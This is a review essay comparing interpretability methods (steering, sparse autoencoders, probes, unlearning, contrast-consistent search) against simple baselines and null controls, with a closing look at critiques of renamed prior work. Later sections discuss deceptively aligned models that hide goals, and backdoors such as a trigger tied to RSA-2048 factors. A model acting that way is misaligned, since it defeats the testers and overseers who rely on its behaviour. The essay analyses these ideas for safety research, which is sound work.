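Prompting steered models best on average, followed by fine-tuning, with SAEs far behind both. Prompting and LoReFT tied on the smaller model, so all of prompting's lead comes from the 9B model. Larger models usually follow instructions better, so the gap may be wider for the models that developers deploy, although two sizes are weak evidence for a trend.

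The line between fine-tuning and steering is also less clear than the headline result suggests. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it works by changing activations, as steering does. They count ReFT-r1, which they introduced in the same paper, as steering, and it came close to the fine-tuned models. Methods that take a direction from the activations without training it to change the model's output did much worse.

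The detection scores are harder to interpret. A classifier that used only word counts, not the model's activations, scored 0.91, close to the best methods. One reason may be that GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages containing the concept while Gemma wrote most of those without it, so a classifier can raise its score somewhat by recognizing each model's style. Scores above 0.9 are therefore weak evidence that a method has found the concept in the activations. The linear probe was also among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering, so good detection didn't imply good steering.

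SAEs were at a disadvantage because their features were labeled automatically, while the other methods learned from examples of the concept itself. The automatic labels often describe individual words rather than broader ideas, and some are wrong. If a feature labeled "bridges" responds to something else, the SAE loses points for failing to produce a concept that the feature never represented. Wu and colleagues tried to correct for this by using the training examples to choose the SAE feature that best detected each concept. The detection score rose from 0.70 to 0.92, but steering did not improve.

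Prompting has not outperformed other methods in every later comparison. In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025), prompting brought models closer to people's judgments than other methods did when the models compared things by kind, but not when they compared them by size. At least some newer benchmarks now include prompting as a standard comparison. *RealControlBench* (2026), for example, has a plain instruction among its eight baselines.

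### Better labels for SAE features

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued that AxBench had underrated SAEs, and replaced the automatic labels with labels based on human tagging. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For every SAE feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active and predicted a tag when that share passed a threshold. They compared these predictions with the users' tags, dropped rare tags and features that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

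With these pairs, SAEs steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline on several forums, with roughly three times the score AxBench reported for SAEs. The improvement seems to come from the new features and labels, because Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with their old labels and got results similar to AxBench's. Prompting still scored higher overall, but SAEs nearly matched it on including the concept, so most of the remaining gap is in fluency and in answering the question.

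When Jørgensen and Hansen strengthened a "China" feature and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing, which scored zero because it didn't answer the question. When they strengthened an "alcohol" feature, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning about drinking. That response scored 1.5. They describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful in research than in production.

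The match with LoRA is weaker evidence than it looks because Jørgensen and Hansen did not run LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. They took its score from the AxBench paper, where Wu and colleagues had measured it on the original concepts. Prompting scored noticeably higher on the tags, probably because they are simpler than the old labels, and LoRA might have improved too. LoRA was also the weakest of AxBench's fine-tuning methods. On the same model, it scored 0.59 and LoReFT scored 0.77.

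The order of selection also differs. AxBench starts with a concept and then looks for a way to produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen searched many features and tags and kept the best-matching pairs, so they tested SAEs on topics that SAEs happen to represent well. A developer who needs to control a particular behavior, such as flattery, can't choose the topic that way. This difference may explain why supervised selection helped in their study but not in AxBench.

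Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each feature and write that AxBench used one value for all features. But the AxBench paper describes choosing the strength separately for each concept, so the two studies differ less on this point than the reply suggests. Jørgensen and Hansen also failed to steer a Llama model well with SAEs, so the result may be specific to the Gemma SAEs.

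The reply shows that SAEs do contain features that can change a model's output in ways that match their labels, which earlier work missed because the labels were bad. But much of the appeal of SAEs was that they could find useful controls without labeled data. The new procedure needs thousands of tagged posts, and anyone who has those could also use them to train ReFT-r1 or compute a difference in means. Jørgensen and Hansen have therefore improved the method but defended a narrower claim. SAEs would have to be compared with those methods on the same tags to show whether they are a good choice when labeled data is available.

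### Probes built from SAE features

SAEs might still help with detection when ordinary probes struggle. A linear probe uses thousands of activation values and can pick up accidental patterns in a small or mislabeled dataset. A probe limited to a few meaningful SAE features should be less prone to this. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as determining whether a headline had appeared on the front page.

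For each task, they found the SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and trained a simple linear classifier on them. They compared it with five standard classifiers trained directly on the activations, trying ten settings for each. To measure how much SAE probes would add to a practitioner's toolkit, they picked whichever method did best on one part of the data and scored it on another, first with only the standard classifiers available and then with the SAE probes added.

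With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes were selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them to the toolkit slightly lowered average performance. Adding them also didn't improve average performance with very little data or very uneven classes. When Kantamneni and colleagues randomly flipped some labels, SAE probes were no better than the standard linear classifier.

SAE probes often did worse than the standard classifier when the test data differed from the training data. In one task, a single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French. The feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

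Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found a possible cause in how much of the text each probe could use. When all probes used only the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use the whole text, as in Bricken and colleagues' work, but the baselines still used only the last token, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the baselines also had a good way to use the whole text, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from giving the SAE probes more of the text.

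The same thing happened with their own early findings. An SAE feature led them to sentences in a standard grammar dataset that were ungrammatical but labeled as correct. This looked like an advantage of the SAE until they found that an ordinary linear classifier could identify the same kind of error. On the mislabeled sentences, however, the feature agreed with the corrected labels considerably more often than the classifier did.

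*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a summary of the project, objects that few studies had rigorously compared SAEs with standard baselines and that most had used indirect measures, such as how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations. An SAE can score well on those measures without being useful for anything else. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares trained SAEs with random ones.

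### Google DeepMind's negative results

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues belonged to the Google DeepMind team that had released the Gemma SAEs, so they had good reason to want SAEs to work. In 2025 they reported on their attempt to use SAEs to detect harmful intent in requests to a model. They trained probes on about 4,000 requests and tested them on data from other sources, including requests disguised in ways absent from the training data.

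An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar requests. Probes based on a single SAE feature were much worse. Probes combining about 20 features did well on requests like those in training but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The SAEs also seemed to lose relevant information, because a linear probe did worse on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations than on the activations themselves.

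The linear probe left no room for improvement, so the experiment could show that SAEs were as good as the probe but not that they were better. The result is still informative because SAEs failed to match the probe. The probe's success may be the more useful finding for anyone who wants to monitor models with little compute.

SAEs did help the team in another way, by exposing a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, and a probe could have exploited that. The researchers removed such differences before training the probes, so the linear probe also benefited from the SAE analysis. They suspect they could have found the flaw by simpler means, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with similar flaws, but are not sure they would have.

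Smith and colleagues then gave SAE research a lower priority. Along with their own experiment, they cited AxBench, the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, Farrell and colleagues' failed attempt to use SAEs for unlearning, and the small number of successes with clear baselines. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behavior, but no longer expected them to transform the field.

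### Unlearning against prompts and filters

Researchers use "unlearning" for several different goals, and each needs its own baseline. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term for removing the influence of specified training examples. If $D$ is the training data and $F$ the part to forget, the goal is

$$\text{Unlearn}(\text{model trained on } D,\; F)\;\approx\;\text{model trained on } D \text{ without } F$$

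The natural baseline is then a model retrained without $F$. But researchers also use "unlearning" to mean lowering the probability of certain answers, scrambling the activations they depend on, or training a model to refuse. Some use DPO to make the model prefer refusals, which is ordinary preference training with a new dataset, so calling it unlearning comes close to relabeling. If the aim is only to keep a model from discussing a subject, the obvious baseline is an instruction or a filter.

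*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) tests both on three benchmarks. The first measures whether a model has forgotten the Harry Potter books. Telling a 7B Llama model to answer as if it had never known the books halved its score for familiarity with them, but even brief fine-tuning did better. A 13B model given the same instruction beat the briefly fine-tuned 7B model, though that comparison mixes the effects of method and model size. The instruction also reduced accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense test unrelated to Harry Potter, from 58% to 19%, compared with 56% after fine-tuning.

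On TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors, the instruction had no effect. A search for the authors' names blocked between 92% and 100% of the questions that the model should no longer answer and none of the others. Nearly every question in TOFU names exactly one author, so matching names is enough to sort them. A high score on this measure is therefore little evidence of what a model has forgotten.

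The third benchmark, WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. Thaker and colleagues compared their guardrails with RMU, a method that fine-tunes the model to disrupt its activations on these topics. The table gives accuracy in percent. Lower is better except in the last column.

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | General knowledge |
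|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 |
| Instruction | 48.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 46.1 |
| Filter on questions | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 56.6 |

This table only partly supports Thaker and colleagues' conclusion that guardrails can be comparable to fine-tuning. Guessing among four choices gives 25%, so in biology RMU removed most of the model's advantage over guessing, while the filter removed less than half. The filter did better in chemistry, where RMU had no effect. The two methods were about equal on general knowledge, but the filter did less harm to legitimate knowledge of related subjects. Accuracy on ordinary virology questions fell from 52% to 48% with the filter and to 26% with RMU.

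In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) got less favorable results for prompting. They applied two prompt-based methods and four fine-tuning methods to the same 3B Llama model and measured how closely each result resembled a model never trained on the authors to be forgotten. Several fine-tuning methods scored above 0.91 on ordinary questions. The prompt-based methods' scores fell to nearly zero as the number of authors to forget grew from 2 to 20, although these methods had looked effective on the measures their inventors used.

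The two studies tested different guardrails and measured different things. A model that was not trained on text about an author will usually give a plausible wrong answer when asked about them, while a filtered model refuses. Thaker and colleagues counted refusals as successes and acknowledged that their filters would fail a test of whether the model resembles a retrained one. Someone could reasonably use the filter to prevent disclosure but could not rely on it to meet a legal duty to delete data.

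Fine-tuning has not settled the matter either. Yoon and colleagues point out that some published safeguards passed their original tests but failed under stronger evaluation. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) cites evidence that unlearning may suppress or obscure knowledge instead of fully removing it, and *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) refers to "the immaturity of current solutions". In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) found that results depend on how researchers define the target, which data they retain and how they test for recovery. They also note that testing the model alone can't show that information has been removed from a larger system, which may keep it in a database or in its memory of past conversations.

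### Which baseline is fair

Jørgensen and Hansen write that prompting "can seem unfair" as a baseline, because developers train models to follow instructions. That is no reason to leave prompting out of the comparison for someone who only wants a model to mention baseball. The objection is much stronger where developers can't use a prompt or can't trust it. For example, a company that publishes a model's weights can't control the prompts other people use. *DUET* (2026) trains the effect of an unlearning instruction into the weights, because removing the instruction can bring the knowledge back.

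Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based on behavior are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while hiding different goals. Asking such a model whether it is being honest would be a poor test. A probe or a steering method doesn't need the model's cooperation, so it might be valuable even if prompting beats it on every ordinary benchmark.

But this argument rules out only prompting as a baseline. Fine-tuning and difference in means don't rely on an instruction either, and both steered better than SAEs in AxBench. Likewise, a linear probe can replace an SAE probe. Supporting the argument would also require a different experiment, because getting a cooperative model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge is weak evidence that a method would control a deceptive one.

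The choice of task can also make a comparison unfair. In an online discussion of the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that probing was a poor test of whether SAEs divide activations into meaningful concepts, because even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that work better on unfamiliar data. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find a concept people care about.

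Marks expects interpretability to be most valuable when nobody has data that isolate what they want to detect or remove. In one experiment, a classifier predicted people's professions partly from their gender. A developer with labeled examples could correct this by ordinary training, but Marks and colleagues found and removed SAE features related to gender without using any gender labels. Other researchers later showed that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than expected, but still thought the approach could help with biases that no list of words would capture. Another participant doubted that such data would often be unavailable, since people with the resources for a large interpretability effort could collect the data instead.

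## Removing the ingredient that is supposed to do the work

A method can beat every baseline and still work for a different reason from the one its inventors give, because a baseline can be an entirely different method. To test the stated reason, researchers can use a null control, which replaces only the credited ingredient with something random or trivial, like a placebo in a drug trial. If the results barely change, the ingredient doesn't explain them.

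The precedent for such tests in interpretability is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers. A classifier with random weights has learned nothing, so a map of what influenced its decision should look very different from the trained classifier's map. Some popular methods produced nearly the same map anyway. Their maps had looked convincing largely because they traced outlines in the image, as a simple edge detector would.

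### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a probe meant to find knowledge stored in a language model, even when the model's answers are false. Researchers usually train probes on statements that people have labeled true or false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to avoid labels because people may be unable to judge a very capable model's claims. They reasoned that truth has a logical structure that few other features of a model share, namely that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

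CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers record the model's activations for both. They then subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe gives each statement a probability of being true, $p_+$ for "Yes" and $p_-$ for "No". Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

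$$\underbrace{\left(p_+-(1-p_-)\right)^2}_{\text{consistency}}+\underbrace{\min(p_+,\,p_-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every input would satisfy this term, but the confidence term penalizes such a probe. The probe's final answer is "Yes" if the average of $p_+$ and $1-p_-$ is above 0.5.

| $p_+$ | $p_-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total loss | Answer |
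|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | None |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | None |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | No |

A probe that classifies "cats are mammals" as true can have the same loss as one that classifies it as false, so the loss alone doesn't determine which probe is right. Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe's answers both as given and reversed, and kept the higher accuracy.

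Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias toward one answer, gave 67.2%. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

### Keeping the pairs and changing the loss

Many researchers credited these results to the logical structure in the loss. Emmons (2023), in *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search*, used a comparison in the original paper to argue that the pairs of statements mattered much more.

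Burns and colleagues also tried two methods that don't use the CCS loss. The first was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. They subtracted each question's "No" activations from its "Yes" activations, ran PCA on the differences, and answered each question according to which side of zero its difference fell on along the main direction. The second method searched for a direction that splits the differences into two clusters.

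| Method | Average of five models (%) | T0 model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 71.2 | 77.6 |
| PCA | 70.1 | 65.3 |
| Search for two clusters | 70.2 | 79.0 |

Emmons quotes slightly lower figures for the alternatives and puts PCA at 97% of CCS's accuracy. That percentage makes PCA look closer to CCS than it is, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. PCA's gain over guessing was 95% of CCS's by the figures in the table and 91% by Emmons's. PCA did much worse on T0, which Burns and colleagues left out of the average because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. But the search for two clusters did slightly better than CCS there, so CCS's loss wasn't essential for T0 either.

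In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues tried a different loss on the same kind of pairs. One setting of this loss produced a probe with weights very similar to those of the CCS probe, and another produced a probe that seemed somewhat more accurate than CCS.

PCA is not a perfect null control, however, because it keeps some of the structure it is supposed to remove. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the scores of the "Yes" and "No" statements along some direction, each averaging zero. PCA looks for the direction that maximizes

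$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)=\mathbb{E}[X^2]+\mathbb{E}[Y^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[XY]$$

The squared terms are large when scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term raises the total when the two scores have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. A pair with scores of 1 and −1 contributes 4, while a pair with scores of 1 and 1 contributes nothing. Emmons credits this analysis to Nora Belrose. The comparison shows that CCS's particular loss is unnecessary, but it doesn't show that consistency is irrelevant. A stricter control would match each "Yes" statement with the "No" statement from a different question.

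### Satisfying the loss without finding knowledge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) attacked the reasoning behind the loss directly in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They proved that for any yes-or-no property of questions, such as having an even number of words, some probe has zero loss and answers according to that property. When a question has the property, the probe gives its "Yes" statement a 1 and its "No" statement a 0. Otherwise it does the reverse. Every pair then adds up to 1 and contains a 0, so both terms of the loss are zero.

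The proof shows that such probes exist, but a linear probe may be unable to represent them, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested whether CCS would find an irrelevant feature. They trained probes to classify movie reviews as positive or negative using the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50% for every method that didn't use labels. PCA and another clustering method sorted the prompts by the added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes. A probe trained with labels still worked well, so the activations did contain information about whether a review was positive or negative.

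A reader of Farquhar and colleagues' forum post on this work found the result puzzling because both statements in a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detected only "Banana" would give them equal probabilities and have a high loss. The explanation in the replies is that the probe gives high probabilities to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed", and subtracting the averages does not remove that combined pattern.

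Real data rarely contain a stray "Banana", but they often contain people's opinions. When the prompts included a randomly chosen opinion from an expert named Alice, the methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the label. In another test, Alice misclassified companies because she disliked capitalism, and the prompt did not state her answer to the final question. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given about companies, while the other methods were mostly correct.

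These experiments show only that CCS can pick out a prominent feature that isn't knowledge. But a developer looking for a model's hidden knowledge has no reliable labels to check whether this has happened. Farquhar and colleagues were more than 95% confident that CCS would not directly help carry out alignment strategies, and about 70% confident of the same for the wider class of methods that look for consistency without labels.

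They also found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. They took this as a sign that the consistency condition has little effect, since in their view PCA "ignores it entirely". This is the weakest part of their case. Belrose's formula shows that PCA does not ignore the condition entirely, and two methods can also agree because they fail on the same hard questions.

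*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that the original CCS experiments all used training data balanced between the two correct answers, and shows that CCS can fail without that balance. Someone who doesn't know the correct answers can't be sure the data is balanced. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS and a probe trained with labels both failed to generalize in very basic ways.

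### Was it a new method?

As part of a wider critique of the field, the interpretability researcher Stephen Casper argued that "contrastive probing" would be a better name for CCS, and that "self-supervised" would be more accurate than "unsupervised" because the method relies on pairs of true and false statements. Casper also objected that Burns and colleagues had not engaged with the literature on probes, although others had trained probes without labels before.

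Emmons describes a precedent for the pairs. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", to find a direction for gender. They subtracted the numerical representation of one word in each pair from that of the other and ran PCA on the differences. Burns and colleagues cite that paper. Running PCA on pairs of statements extends its method fairly directly, from single words to whole sentences and from gender to truth.

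But on this evidence CCS is not a relabeling, because neither Casper nor Emmons identifies an earlier method that uses the same pairs and the same loss. "Contrastive probing" names only a broad category. Casper's complaint is better understood as a warning that the new name could keep researchers from connecting CCS to relevant earlier work.

Null controls can't settle whether a method is new, since an old method under a new name can also pass one. Harmony search is a special case of evolution strategies, but its memory does contribute to its performance. The algorithm would almost certainly do much worse if the memory held random solutions instead of good ones.

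The work on CCS still produced useful results. Emmons was most enthusiastic about the contrast pairs and recommended PCA on their differences as a starting point for later work. Farquhar and colleagues also thought the pairs might remain useful. Burns and colleagues had shown that a probe can be more accurate than the model's own answers. When they began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of the UnifiedQA model fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is weaker evidence about lying than it seems, because correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the added text may just have been unfamiliar.

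### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

For SAEs, the credited ingredient is the structure a language model has learned. Researchers often judge an SAE by automated interpretability. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and explains what the feature represents. A model then uses the explanation to predict where the feature will be active. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that SAE features consistently beat its baselines on such a test.

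*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of the saliency test to SAEs. It compares SAEs trained on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. The interpretability scores were similar in many settings, and for the largest model they overlapped.

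A further control helps to explain why. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, the scores fell to about chance. A network with random weights normally gives each occurrence of a word the same starting vector, so an SAE can find a feature for that word. In one untrained network, for example, a feature responded to "trainers" in passages about tennis coaching, medical simulators and running shoes. An explanation that only names the word will predict well when such a feature activates, even though the network has learned nothing.

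The trained and random networks did differ in a way that the interpretability scores didn't capture. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different words. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a greater variety of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, while features in the random models remained tied to one word or a few. The metric is therefore at least partly at fault, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs fail to find what a model has learned.

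The result also depends on the model and the data. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that interpretability scores did distinguish trained from random single-layer networks, and Heap and colleagues saw a larger gap between the two in their smaller models. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Unlike "trainers", a chess concept such as a fork doesn't correspond to a single recurring symbol.

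### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is, and a decoder, which stores a direction for each feature and adds up the directions of the active features to reconstruct the model's activations. The researchers froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, they let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

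The table shows results for one SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Probing is how accurately the single best feature identifies a concept. Editing measures whether changing the SAE's features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

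| Version | Reconstruction | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their controls "match" trained SAEs. They support this in the abstract with a probing score of 0.69 and an editing score of 0.73, but no single control achieved both scores. Across three layers in two language models, trained SAEs were significantly better than the controls in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

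The scores should also be measured relative to guessing, which gives 0.5 in probing. By that measure, the SAE with a frozen decoder kept 87% of the trained SAE's advantage. This is strong evidence that the probing score is a poor test of learned features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the frozen SAE scores well because, among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

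The editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving the others unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Measured from that baseline, the SAE with a frozen decoder kept only a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage. In a later layer of the same model, the controls came close to the trained SAE, but the trained SAE itself scored just 0.51, barely better than making no edit.

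The control that did best at editing was also the least random. It required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A direction can meet that limit and still have a similarity of 0.6 with something it has learned, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The control therefore weakens the credited ingredient, learned directions, without removing it. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell to 0.68. It fell to about 0.56 when they froze the directions completely, so learned directions do seem to matter for editing.

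A separate experiment better supports their doubts about reconstruction. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained four SAE designs on them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the SAEs reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so that version of the task was solvable. The other three still found almost none, despite reproducing about 67% of the variation. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real ones, and TopK showed no similar advantage over its frozen controls on real activations.

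## Tracing ideas through the earlier literature

Finding out who had an idea first requires reading the older literature, including work that used other names for it, because experiments can't show this. In 2023 Stephen Casper, who wanted contrast-consistent search called "contrastive probing", did this reading for interpretability research in the AI safety community. Casper accused the community of having "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several existing lines of work.

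Casper and colleagues had earlier surveyed more than 300 works on the inner workings of neural networks. Only four of the survey's 21 subsections drew substantially on the safety community's work, and one covered circuits, that community's most popular approach. Casper had also often heard members of the community advise newcomers to start projects rather than spend much time reading.

### Superposition and disentanglement

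A single neuron often responds to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues called such neurons "polysemantic", and they used "superposition" for the way a layer stores concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons. Casper found several older names for similar ideas. Bengio and colleagues described "entangled" representations in 2012, and a large literature on disentangling them followed. Thorpe wrote about "distributed coding" in 1989. Arora and colleagues had already used "superposition" in 2016 for the vectors of words with several meanings. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of polysemantic neurons back to work from 1986.

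These terms overlap but are not synonyms. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and cats activate them at (0.7, 0.7) and cars at (0.7, −0.7). The first neuron responds to both, so the layer is entangled. But the two directions are at right angles, so rotating the axes can give each concept its own axis.

Now suppose the layer stores three concepts, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). No rotation can give three concepts separate axes in two dimensions. A detector for the first concept outputs 1 when that concept is present and −0.5 when either of the others is, so the concepts interfere. Entanglement covers both examples, but superposition means only this kind of overlap. The closest precedents for superposition are therefore the work of Thorpe, who studied how a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, and that of Arora and colleagues. The disentanglement literature matches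 it less closely.

Casper accepted that Olah and colleagues knew of the disentanglement literature, and that a 2022 paper from the same line of work discussed it much more thoroughly. One reader objected that Casper had not identified an older paper that made the same points with similar experiments. Casper replied that the real problem was confusion and duplicated work, and reported having been "confused and limited" by the difference in terminology.

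That is some evidence of harm, but an example of a useful result that the safety community had missed would make it stronger. The podcast host Daniel Filan asked for one in a May 2023 interview. Casper said the disentanglement literature had richer work on the problem, and gave the example of softmax linear units.

### Softmax linear units and lateral inhibition

Elhage and colleagues introduced softmax linear units in 2022 to make neurons easier to interpret. An activation function turns a neuron's input into its output, and most such functions treat each neuron separately. This one makes the neurons in a layer compete. If the inputs are $x_1, \dots, x_n$, neuron $i$ outputs

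$$x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

With two neurons and inputs of 4 and 1, the outputs are 3.81 and 0.05, so the stronger neuron almost silences the weaker one. If both inputs are 4, each neuron outputs only 2. This favors representing a concept with one neuron instead of spreading it over several.

Neuroscientists call this kind of suppression lateral inhibition. Casper pointed out that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, already used a form of it, dividing each unit's output by a quantity that grew with its neighbors' activity. But AlexNet's designers wanted better accuracy and used a different formula. Casper also mentioned earlier work that used lateral inhibition to reduce entanglement, which is closer in purpose, but did not identify a method with the same formula. On this evidence, softmax linear units apply a known principle in a new way.

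Filan objected that the 2022 paper itself names lateral inhibition as something that could reduce polysemanticity, so its authors hardly needed to reinvent it. Casper agreed that they probably knew the background, but argued instead that the wider community might treat this one technique in isolation and overlook others. That criticism may be fair, but it concerns what people read and doesn't show that anyone relabeled a method.

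### Circuit analysis and program synthesis

A circuit is a group of network components that together produce some behavior. Casper divides circuit analysis into proposing a mechanism and testing it, and argues that the first step amounts to writing a program that describes the network. Computer scientists have long tried to automate writing programs. Program synthesis starts from a description of the task, program induction from examples of inputs and outputs, and program translation from a program in another language, which here would be the network's weights.

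All three are hard, and existing methods mostly fail on large problems. Casper concluded that circuit researchers had avoided the difficulty by choosing tasks so simple that a person could guess the program. They could instead have built on existing tools that extract decision trees or short programs from networks.

One reader found words such as "reinventing" and "renaming" "far too strong" for this case. Another pointed out that circuit researchers had often compared their work to reverse-engineering compiled software. Casper replied that they had drawn the analogy without taking any methods from it. A third reader wondered whether every scientific model would count as program synthesis by this reasoning, since equations for the motion of the stars can also be used to predict that motion.

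Filan added that someone analyzing a network has the task description, the examples and the weights. They might also aim for only a partial understanding of the network, much as a type checker finds certain errors in a program without working out everything the program does. Casper liked this idea but knew of few attempts at it.

This is the weakest example of relabeling among Casper's cases, because the two fields share a problem but not a procedure. Casper's warning about difficulty could still be right. A researcher who knows how program synthesis has fared has good reason to doubt that success on tiny tasks will carry over to large models.

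### Deceptive alignment and trojans

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden flaw that an attacker plants in a model, usually by tampering with its training data. The model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. Casper called finding and fixing deceptive alignment "an almost identical technical problem" to finding and fixing trojans, because in both cases the bad behavior appears only on inputs that testers are unlikely to try. In an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, a model behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a number chosen because it is extremely hard to factor. This flaw differs from a trojan with the same trigger only in its origin.

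One reader replied that deception is a fuzzier category. Whether a model is deceptive depends partly on how it reasons, and its behavior does not have to change sharply in response to a cue. For example, a model that made every safety report slightly too favorable would have no trigger to find.

Casper's comparison works because its definition of deception covers any misbehavior that testing is unlikely to bring out, whether or not the model is hiding it on purpose. That definition leaves out much of what distinguishes deception from other hidden flaws. Casper was more cautious in the summary at the end of the series, calling the two challenges "very similar (but not entirely equivalent)".

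The comparison has still been useful. Casper and colleagues planted trojans in networks to test interpretability tools, which works well because the person who planted the trojan knows what the tool should find. A tool that passes such a test can find triggers, but it might miss deception that has no trigger.

### The value of reframing and the risk of hindsight

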